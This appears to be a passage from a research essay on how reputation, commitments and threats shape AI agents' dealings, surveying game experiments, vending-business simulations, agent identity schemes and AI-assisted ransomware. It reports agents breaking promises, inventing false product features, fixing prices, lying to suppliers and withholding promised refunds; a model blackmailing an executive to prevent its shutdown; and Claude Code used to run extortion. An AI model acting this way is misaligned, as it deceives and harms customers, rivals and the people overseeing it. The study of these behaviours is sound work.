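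When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both began by promising to order the cheap meal and then ordering the expensive one. Within a few rounds both were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive meal, and trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4, although the agents were no more cooperative than before.

A lone Llama agent did badly in the same game. Among four GPT-5.2 agents it earned 0.82 per round to their 2.37, and among four Claude agents it earned 0.02 to their 2.62. It tended to order the cheap meal when the others promised to do the same, but they then ordered the expensive one. The gap lasted all ten rounds because the Llama agent saw every breach but did not seem to act on what it saw. Letting it announce last, after hearing everyone else, increased its losses.

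*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied nine models in games played once and found broken promises in about 56.6% of scenarios. Most of the models gave no sign in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models may not have treated the promises as their own, which may explain why they ignored them.

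### Judging strangers by their records

A ransomware group rarely meets the same victim twice, so its reputation has to reach new victims. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that kept the same partner with agents that met a new partner each round and could see that partner's past behaviour. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was told to maximise its own points.

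One of the four games Tewolde and colleagues used was the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. To combine results across the games, the researchers rescaled them so that 0 means everyone defected and 1 means everyone cooperated.

Agents who met only once averaged 0.07, while agents who kept the same partner averaged 0.59. Agents who met new partners and saw their recent records averaged 0.32, but the average fell to 0.23 when they could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. Enforceable contracts produced the highest average, 0.80. The researchers ran each combination of models only three times, and the averages for repeated play and for recent records alone are each uncertain by about 0.14 either way. Reputation clearly helped compared with a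 single meeting, but it is uncertain exactly how much worse it did than repeated play.

The agents had trouble using the records. When they could see them, 58% of their written explanations mentioned uncertainty about what the other player intended. Against a partner who had defected in the previous round, they defected 80–100% of the time. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. A good record is worth protecting only if it earns better treatment than none. (This comparison isn't entirely fair, because players lacked a record only in the first round, and cooperation may have declined after that for other reasons.)

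Most surprisingly, agents that relied on records cooperated more when the game was likely to end sooner. Tewolde and colleagues had the prisoner's dilemma continue after each round with a fixed probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, which works like a discount factor. On average, there are 2.3 later rounds at the lowest probability and nine at the highest. Defecting against a cooperative partner gains 1 point immediately, but loses 1 point in every later round if others respond by defecting. Cooperation should therefore be worthwhile at all three probabilities, and most attractive in the longest games.

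Theory allows for low cooperation in the long games, because if all the agents expect each other to defect, each does best by defecting, however long the game lasts. But it doesn't explain why a shorter future should improve cooperation. One possible explanation is that models handle long histories badly. Showing the agents fewer past rounds also improved cooperation.

Shorter games could also look more cooperative because the first round makes up a larger share of them, even if no agent thinks about the future. Suppose agents cooperate 60% of the time in the first round and 20% of the time afterwards. They would then cooperate 32% of the time over an average game of 3.3 rounds, but only 24% over an average game of ten.

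### Gossip

A different experiment, reported in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), found that longer horizons do increase cooperation. Agents took turns deciding whether to give something up for a stranger who would gain more than the giver lost. No pair met twice, so the recipient could never repay the favour. In one version, only the two agents involved knew what had happened. In the other, the recipient could post a message to everyone, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

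An agent that gives in one round is due to receive in the next. If others help only those with a clean record, giving is worthwhile when the discount factor is at least what the giver gives up divided by what the recipient gains. If the recipient gains five times what the giver gives up, the threshold is 0.2, and the main experiments used a discount factor of 0.99.

| Model | Type | Gave without gossip | Gave with gossip |
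|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | chat | 8% | 60% |

These are averages of five runs, and the margins for Qwen and Gemini are more than 20 percentage points either way. The agents believed the game would go on indefinitely, but each decided only four times whether to give.

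When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to give, even with gossip, as backward induction predicts. Some chat models kept giving. Lowering the discount factor also reduced giving, especially among the reasoning models.

Gossip still worked fairly well when some agents lied. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that gave nothing, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than these two, because they compared the messages with their own experience.

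The two studies differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. The records in CoopEval showed what a partner had done, but agents had to work out whether a past defection was selfish or a fair response to a cheat, whereas gossip messages included a judgement. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a plain 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents knew that 1 meant good, and several models did worse even then.

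Zhu and colleagues also reported results for one model at a time, while CoopEval mixed six models. An agent may cooperate more easily with copies of itself, because they are likely to draw the same conclusions from the same message.

### Bad ratings that cost sales

In both of those studies, cooperation and defection were easy to tell apart. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI merchants whose lies were only sometimes exposed. The competing merchants wrote product listings and could invent features such as waterproofing. Some misled buyers complained, and so did some satisfied ones by mistake. A merchant with too many complaints lost part of its star rating and, as a result, some sales.

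The merchants ran on Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini-2.5-Flash. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the features they added were false, despite instructions to be honest. Lower ratings and lost sales alone barely changed this.

Yang and colleagues then added a short note that appeared only after a merchant's rating had fallen. It told the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them, but it didn't mention honesty. With this note and reminders of it in later rounds, the share of false claims fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had made false claims most often, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A general note about reflection, shown at the same points, had no effect.

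Without the lasting reminder, the merchants went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered. When every round included an explanation of how lies led to lost sales, they often talked about correcting themselves, but about half of their added claims were still false.

The merchants could see their ratings fall, but apparently didn't connect this with their own lies until something prompted them to. Punishment can't deter an agent that doesn't make this connection. But all four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and each trial lasted only six rounds. A newer model might make the connection unaided, and might then notice which lies rarely lead to complaints.

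### Price-fixing and unpaid refunds

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has given newer models more opportunities to make and break deals. In its test, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and handles refund demands, and its score is the money it has at the end. In a version called Arena, several agents run competing machines in the same place and can email each other.

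In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the solo test with about $8,000. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". According to Claude World, an unsigned website, the model's review of the year listed avoiding refunds among its successes. The score counts only money, so a model that tries to maximise it has no reason to pay a promised refund unless unpaid refunds drive customers away.

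Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 also formed a price-fixing cartel in Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier versions, and found no instances of the earlier versions' deception. The deception returned with Claude Fable 5, which, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

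An agent can do well without cheating. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Altman was praising his own company's model, but he was citing Andon Labs' results.

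In July 2026, Andon Labs put GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in competition. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

By undercutting the others, Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance to take most of their customers. Cartel theory suggests that it should have kept to the agreement. Only the final balance counted, so a dollar earned in the last month was worth as much as one earned in the first. If cheating would end the agreement for good, an agent with most of the year ahead stood to lose much more than it could gain. Sol may have expected its rivals not to notice or retaliate, or it may not have looked that far ahead.

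Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site. One contest can't show whether cheating helped Sol win. Vending Times reports in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) that the agents wrote to each other under pseudonyms. They therefore couldn't check how their rivals had behaved in earlier tests.

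### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

None of these agents threatened anyone to get a better deal. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model publicly signalled what it would do, then chose an action that could differ from the signal. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair met six times, and each model played itself once.

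Claude and GPT-5.2 acted as they had signalled in 72–75% of turns, and Gemini in 50%. The models rated Gemini "not credible" more than twice as often as the other two. Payne had designed their memory so that old events faded but major betrayals did not, which may itself have made broken promises matter more.

Claude kept its word 84% of the time when little was at stake. Once a crisis had reached the nuclear level, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust to exploit later. But in the passage Payne quotes as evidence, Claude gives its "catastrophic" military position as the reason for escalating and doesn't mention building trust. It may simply have kept its word when doing so risked little and broken it when it was losing.

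GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem. Its rivals stopped believing its threats. In one game with a fixed deadline, it repeatedly signalled more force than it used. On the final turn, it signalled and chose a large nuclear strike, which an accident built into the simulation turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini, its opponent, had predicted a conventional attack, citing the gap between what GPT-5.2 said and did.

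Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a token gesture to complete surrender, and never used any of them. Payne suggests that they may have treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation. If so, threats against them could not work. Because no model gave in, the games can't show whether a model would have spared an opponent that did.

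Anthropic's blackmail experiment of 2025 was closer to ordinary extortion. Anthropic gave a model control of a fictional company's email, where the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In one message that Anthropic published, the model threatened to reveal the affair but promised to keep it secret if he cancelled the shutdown. The experiment ended there, so it didn't show whether the model would have kept its promise. The model also had only one victim, so it had no reputation to protect. To test the theory, an agent would have to face a series of victims who each knew how it had treated the earlier ones.

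### Valuing a reputation or imitating people who do

An agent could keep a promise because it has worked out that a good reputation will benefit it, or because it learned from human writing that people usually keep their promises. An agent that calculates should keep its promises more often when the future matters more or when others are more likely to find out if it breaks them. One that imitates people may stick to the pattern it learned even when the incentives change.

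In the gossip study, the reasoning models gave nothing without gossip, gave generously with it, and mostly stopped giving when the game had a known end. They seem to have been calculating what served them best, but the prompts told them to pursue their own long-term interest. The game is also standard in research on cooperation, so the models could have been repeating an answer they had seen in training.

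The agents in CoopEval seem to have relied less on calculation. When they kept the same partner, changing the chance of another round made no difference to how much they cooperated, which would fit a learned habit of returning favours. They also did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is so common in training data. But the agents don't seem to have copied people exactly. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more generous when their reward would come from third parties than when it would come from the person they had helped, whereas the agents cooperated less when they had to rely on third parties.

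If imitation explains much of what agents do, telling a model to play a particular kind of person should change its behaviour. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 20 personas, such as a teacher who always keeps her word and a car salesman who thinks mainly of profit. Each then played 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini. If both players split, they got 3 points each, and a player who stole from a splitter got 5.

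Both sides split in about 74% of rounds. Personas written as self-interested or analytical stole more often than trusting or dutiful ones, but the effect depended on the model. Phi4 and Ministral 3 nearly always split, whatever their persona, while Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 varied more. Each persona played only two sessions with each model, one at each randomness setting, and only two of the 20 personas were analytical. Ministral 3 often revealed its choice in conversation before the two sides decided, which gave its opponent an unusual advantage.

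Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, compared 11 models with 50 people in 24 games, and scored what each player did, what it wrote as its reasoning and what it told the others. They conclude that people were more consistent across the three than the models were. Their average scores for the hardest games only partly support this. People's three scores were within about 7 points of each other on a 100-point scale. Those of DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a reasoning model, were up to 36 points apart, but those of Claude Opus 4.5 were only about 2 points apart. The scores measure quality as well as honesty, so similar scores don't prove that a player meant what it said.

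Anyone who relies on an agent's promise needs to know which explanation is right. An agent that calculates may break its promise as soon as it expects nobody to find out. An agent that has learned to imitate honest people might keep its word anyway, but a new prompt or version could change its habits without warning. Andon Labs found much less cheating in Claude Opus 4.8 than in earlier versions, but then found cheating again in Fable 5.

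## AI agents in use: what a reputation could attach to

Reputation can restrain an AI agent only if something, such as a name, carries its record from one deal to the next, other parties can see that record, and someone loses out if it is bad. A ransomware group roughly meets these conditions, because it has a name, victims' advisers remember what it did, and its members live on the ransoms. An AI agent may meet none of them. A good record may also be a poor guide to an agent's next deal, because a new model or prompt can change whether the agent keeps its promises.

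### Whose record is it?

Suppose a hotel chain uses an AI agent to sell rooms. The agent promises a tour operator 50 rooms at a fixed price, then sells them to someone who pays more. After the tour operator complains, the chain rewrites the agent's prompt and moves it to another company's model. The bad record could belong to the chain, the agent, the old prompt or the old model.

| Who or what carries the record | What happens after the change |
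|---|---|
| The running copy that broke the deal | It has stopped running, and nobody will meet it again |
| The prompt and memory | The new prompt starts with a clean record |
| The old model | The chain escapes the record, while the model's other users share the blame |
| The company that developed the old model | It keeps the record, even if the chain's prompt caused the breach |
| The agent's account | It keeps the record, but a different agent now uses it |
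| The hotel chain | It keeps the record, if others can tell that the agent was its own |

To predict what the agent will do next, a tour operator needs to know about its current model and prompt. But only the chain chose the prompt and kept the extra money, so only a record attached to the chain gives anyone there a reason to prevent another breach.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, meaning one running copy with a particular user and history. People could use the identifier to look up past incidents involving that instance, its user, that version of the system or all versions. An aircraft's tail number similarly leads to the history of that aircraft and to information about every aircraft of its type.

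Another proposal, *Binding Agent ID* (2025), treats an agent's program as its identity and uses biometrics to tie the agent to the person who operates it. An operator then can't secretly replace the program and keep the old one's reputation.

### One record for millions of copies

A single business's agent may make too few deals for anyone to judge it. If it breaks 1% of its promises, there is a 37% chance that it will keep all of its first 100. Pooling the records of a million deals by copies of the same model would narrow the estimated rate to between about 0.98% and 1.02%.

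That precise figure could still mislead, because it would be the same whether every copy broke one promise in a hundred or 1% of owners told their agents to cheat every time and the rest were honest. Pooling also weakens each owner's incentive to keep promises, as it does for small ransomware groups that victims can't tell apart. An owner whose agent makes 100 of the million deals can change the overall rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. The developer has much more reason to care about the rate, because a bad one could drive away customers everywhere.

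Copies also share weaknesses, so if a rival finds a message that persuades one copy to abandon a deal, the same message may work on the others. One copy's broken deal is therefore much stronger evidence about the other copies than one salesman's dishonesty is about his colleagues.

Even a very reliable AI model will sometimes fail in public. If it breaks one promise in 100,000, a million deals will produce about ten breaches. In the basic ransomware model, one breach ended all trust. No widely used AI model could keep a reputation under that rule, so the people and agents who deal with it would have to consider how often it breaks promises, not just the worst reported cases.

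### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

People trading on the early internet could also escape a bad record by changing their names. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) modelled a large population whose members meet in random pairs each round. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the history of any name.

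If players can't change names, they can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, so a player gains nothing by cheating. If new names are free, a cheat can take one and pass as a newcomer. The players could all agree to stop cooperating after any breach, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everybody.

The solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes cheat them. Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round. An established player who cheats outside this arrangement gains 1 immediately but then has to start again under a new name. If established players cheat about 58% of the newcomers they meet, the prospect of starting again is enough to deter him. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to about 0.95, and honest newcomers bear most of the loss.

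To deter cheats, a new name has to be worth less than an old one with a good record. Nobody can tell an honest newcomer from a cheat who has changed names, so both have to be treated worse than players with a good record. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better than this in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

The loss grows with turnover. If a fifth of the players leave each round, the average payoff falls to about 0.89. The proof covers only cases where fewer than 30% leave each round, so that players stay for more than three rounds on average. An agent that someone starts for one purchase and then shuts down won't benefit from its dues, although its owner might.

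An entry fee can replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat will also keep out poor honest players. Friedman and Resnick preferred a certificate that gives each person only one name, for life, in each setting. With suitable encryption, the issuer can check whether a person already has a name without learning what it is. For AI agents, the issuer would have to allow one name per owner, because one owner can run any number of copies of an agent.

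### An open registry and its fake reviews

The largest open experiment so far uses ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. The standard went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines every registration and rating up to 13 May.

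| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a deal | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

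The registry doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can open a second account and rate from there. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. Xiong and colleagues looked for such attacks by tracing which account had first sent money to each reviewer, and flagged reviewers with a common source. A common source doesn't prove an attack, since an honest company might also fund many accounts. But the largest groups went through long lists of agents giving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent reviewing.

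Faking a reputation is very easy because the registry's own summary is a plain average and ratings have practically no limits, so one extreme rating can cancel all the others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would help only a little, because most agents have so few ratings. One more perfect score would raise the typical agent's average to 90.

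An owner may therefore have bought an agent's good record on this registry for a few cents, and a rival may have created a bad one. An owner can also sell an agent's identity and its ratings to someone who has done nothing to earn them. Little money depends on the ratings so far. Half of the agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received 70 cents or less.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting each reviewer's influence and giving weight to reviewers who can show evidence of a deal. Requiring such evidence would make fake reviews more expensive, though an owner could still pay its own agent from a second account. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes to limit how much trust honest agents extend to any one part of a network. A cheat could then create any number of fake identities without increasing the total trust extended to that part.

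### What agents reveal about themselves

Most agents that browse ordinary websites don't reliably identify themselves, so the sites can't build a record of their behaviour. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covered 30 agent products and found that 21 had no documented policy of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only seven published stable technical identifiers, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from.

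Companies that detect bots have begun to support such signatures through a scheme called Web Bot Auth. *FP-Agent* (2026) points out that the scheme doesn't help with agents that choose not to identify themselves. Agents have good reason not to, because a site may refuse them before they have had any chance to earn a good record. In tests on popular and lesser-known websites, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one site in five refused an agent that declared itself as AI. Most of the refusals stopped when the agent claimed to be an ordinary browser.

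Several newer schemes would tie an agent to an organisation. Agent Name Service links an agent to a domain name, with certificates and a public log that others can check. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, took on the scheme in November 2026 with support from 11 organisations, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). The scheme's specifications are still drafts. The example on Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* includes both a domain and a version number, so a customer could check the record of the owner and of the current version. New domains are cheap, so the scheme reassures customers most when a firm uses a domain it has spent years building up.

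GLEIF, the foundation behind the identity codes that companies use in financial transactions, has proposed extending its system to show who sent an agent, what it may do and for how long (McConvey, 2026, *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*). The US standards agency, NIST, is considering ways to trace an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. Its February 2026 concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

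Certificates can also attract untrustworthy applicants. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a certificate, and one study found that the sites TRUSTe certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it didn't.

### Who loses by a bad record

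An agent with no money and no memory of earlier deals loses nothing when customers stop trusting it. A bad record can still change its behaviour, but in practice mainly through people. The owner can rewrite the prompt, the developer can retrain the model, or someone can point out the bad consequences of its conduct to the agent, as the note to merchants did in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

A good reputation can make cheating more tempting, even for an owner who cares about future income. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that gets business through its reputation but can steal from clients, abandon its name and start again. As its reputation grows, clients trust it with more money, so it has more future income to lose but also more to steal.

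Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent earns a 5% fee on the money it handles each month and could steal 80% of that money. Starting again under a new name costs 100. If the agent handles 100 a month, theft brings in 80, less than the cost of a new name. If it handles 1,000, theft brings in 800, which leaves its owner 650 ahead after paying for the new name and giving up a fee of 50. Ignoring discounting and running costs, theft pays if the new name can attract the same business within 13 months.

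A deposit can remove this temptation. If the agent has to deposit 70% of the money it handles and loses the deposit when it steals, theft at the higher volume brings in 800 but costs 700 in lost deposit and 100 for a new name. That leaves nothing, so the owner would rather have the fee. Gatta and colleagues warn that a deposit also makes honest work less profitable, because it ties up money that could earn a return elsewhere. A deposit also works only if someone can establish that a theft took place.

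The rest of an established firm's business acts something like a deposit, because the firm could lose part of it if its agent broke a deal. Suppose the agent brings in 5% of the firm's income, and a scandal over a broken deal would drive away a tenth of all its customers. The firm would then lose about twice as much as the agent brings in. Deleting the agent wouldn't avoid that loss, and the firm can't easily change its own name.

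Customers can also sue the firm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that AI agents are not legal entities, so nobody can sue them. Tying an agent to a company gives it the benefit of what Schelling called the right to be sued. The link need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's identity and reveal it only after harm occurs, much as a licence plate lets the authorities identify a driver when other motorists can't. This protects owners with good reasons for privacy, but it supports a reputation only if customers can still tell which agents have the same owner.

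### Criminals who use AI to extort

Criminals can't tie their agents to a legal identity, so any trust they earn depends on a group's name. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* says one reason modern ransomware became profitable is that groups built distinct brands, partly to win victims' trust in negotiations. It finds little evidence that AI has changed this business model. Criminals mostly use AI for routine work such as writing phishing emails and fixing code.

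In one case, AI did much more of the extortion. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a data extortion campaign that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The campaign targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude decided which data to steal, studied victims' finances to set the ransoms and wrote alarming ransom notes.

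All of this helps a criminal frighten victims and choose a price, but it doesn't help victims judge whether the criminal will delete the data. A language model can write a convincing promise even for a criminal who doesn't intend to keep it.

AI may also help attackers find out how sensitive stolen files are. RUSI cites a GuidePoint report that a group called FulcrumSec used a language model to search a victim's data for leverage during the negotiation.

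In theory, automation could make a ransomware group more reliable, because an AI agent could make it cheaper to deliver working keys. In the basic model of ransomware, when delivery costs little, even a group that cares little about the ransom from its next victim keeps its promises, provided that future victims hear about breaches.

But automation can also produce more attacks than a group can handle. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* describes hackers launching so many AI-based attacks that they don't have time to collect ransoms. Such a group is unlikely to help a victim whose key is faulty. Cl0p seems to have had a similar problem after the MOVEit theft.

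AI also makes it easier for people with no track record to start carrying out ransomware attacks. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a seller of AI-generated ransomware, whose customers would not need to write their own. If many of them attack under new names, victims will find it harder to tell groups apart, and each attacker will have less reason to keep a promise.

The known cases don't settle which effect is stronger. Established groups are using AI too. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an attack by the 3AM ransomware group in which a person did some of the work and an AI agent did the rest. In the JADEPUFFER case, a human chose the targets and oversaw every stage, although press reports had presented it as ransomware run by AI agents. The 84% figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* is less informative, because a link to AI could mean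 anything from a phishing email to an automated break-in.

AI may do the most damage to promises to delete stolen data. Ransomware groups often steal whole databases and have lacked the time and the English skills to search them. RUSI thinks AI could help them find what is worth selling, and a criminal marketplace called Leak Bazaar opened in March 2026 to make money from such data. In the earlier example with a one-in-five chance of discovery, if AI tripled what a group could gain by selling a victim's data, the lowest discount factor at which keeping the promise is worthwhile for the group would rise from 0.80 to 0.92.

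Better sorting also threatens victims who paid years ago. A group that kept copies of their files may have had no practical way to find the valuable ones at the time, but it can now search the copies with a language model.

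## Commitment and coercion among AI systems

An AI agent that nobody can track from one deal to the next has little reputation to lose, so others have little reason to believe its promises. But unlike a kidnapper, an AI agent can show the other side the instructions that will decide its next move. If nobody can change those instructions afterwards, they act as a commitment, even in a one-off deal between strangers.

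### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program can read the other's code before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The programs match, so both players get 2. If one player switches to any other program, the programs no longer match, so the other player's program defects and the switcher gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation holds even if they meet only once.

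This equilibrium is fragile because adding even a comment to one program's code makes the other defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. Two companies that wrote their agents separately would not produce identical code.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to what another program does rather than how its code is written. With a small probability, such as 5%, it cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating, and all the earlier ones copy it. With a 5% chance each time, this takes 20 runs on average. A program that always defects meets cooperation only 5% of the time and averages 1.1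 points, well below the 2 it could get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the method to tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, but the method needs no earlier round. It is harder to extend to larger groups. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), each simulation in a three-player game starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations multiplies.

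Another kind of program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) shows that such programs can cooperate without having identical code and never cooperate with a defector. Two of them will find the proofs they need and cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend circularly on the other's.

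These results assume that one agent can predict what another will do from its code. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them whether it will honour a hotel booking. Running a copy of the agent would reveal more, but many developers keep their models' numbers secret, and the copy would also need the agent's prompt and memory. Even then, whoever ran the copy would need proof that it matched the agent they were dealing with.

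Even partial knowledge of each other may help AI systems cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models programs that have only partial information about each other, which they might get by questioning the other model or knowing which company made it. In simulated prisoner's dilemmas, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain.

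### Contracts and deposits

If a contract controls what an agent can gain by cheating, others don't have to read its code. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* explains that legal contracts are conditional commitments, because each party agrees to be bound only if the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting always gains a player 1 point, so a contract that fines defectors more than 1 point makes cooperation the best choice. In CoopEval, enforceable contracts produced more cooperation than reputation did.

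A fine is no use against an agent that has no money or whose owner nobody can find. Escrow solves this by having a neutral third party hold the money until a condition is met. If both players deposit 1.5 points before the game, the third party can keep a defector's deposit.

An escrow holder must be able to check whether the condition has been met, though it can do so after the event. A ransomware victim could in principle place the ransom in escrow until the decryption key worked, but no escrow holder could confirm that the group had deleted every copy of the stolen data.

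### The same tools can enforce threats

An agent in the prisoner's dilemma could submit a program that cooperates two thirds of the time with a program that always cooperates, and always defects against any other program. A player who reads this code averages about 1.33 points by always cooperating and at most 1 otherwise, so it cooperates, and the extortionist averages about 2.33. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, note that commitments like these can support any possible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone, including very lopsided outcomes.

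Deposits can enforce threats too. In the one-off ransom game, the firm lost 100 if the criminal published its files and an expected 30 if he secretly kept them. Keeping the files was worth 7 more to the criminal than publishing them, and 5 more than deleting them. He could make his threat to publish credible by depositing more than 7, which he would lose if the firm refused to pay and he didn't publish. He could make his promise to delete the files credible by depositing more than 5, which he would lose if the firm paid and he didn't delete them.

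| What the criminal makes credible | Most the firm will pay |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only the assurance | 30 |
| Only the threat | 70 |
| Both | 100 |

A credible threat to publish the files is worth more to this criminal than a credible assurance that he will delete them. The threat is also easier to arrange, since an escrow holder can check whether he has published the files but not whether he has deleted them. The assurance is worth something by itself only because he would otherwise keep the files for his own profit. If he had nothing to gain from keeping or publishing them, the firm would pay nothing because it could safely refuse.

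Commitment is only one of the conditions that make extortion likely. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists several others.

| Factor | What makes extortion more likely |
|---|---|
| Payoffs | The threatener has much to gain and little to lose, and giving in costs the target far less than the harm would |
| Effect on onlookers | Carrying out threats earns fear or respect, and the target doesn't expect giving in to attract more threats |
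| Prediction | Unclear, even if each side can predict the other perfectly |
| Commitment devices | The threatener has more of them than the target |
| Counterthreats | The target can't retaliate |
| Other agents | Most are indifferent to extortion or would give in themselves |
| Shared values | The threat harms nothing that other powerful agents care about |
| Preparation | The target has no allies or defences in place |

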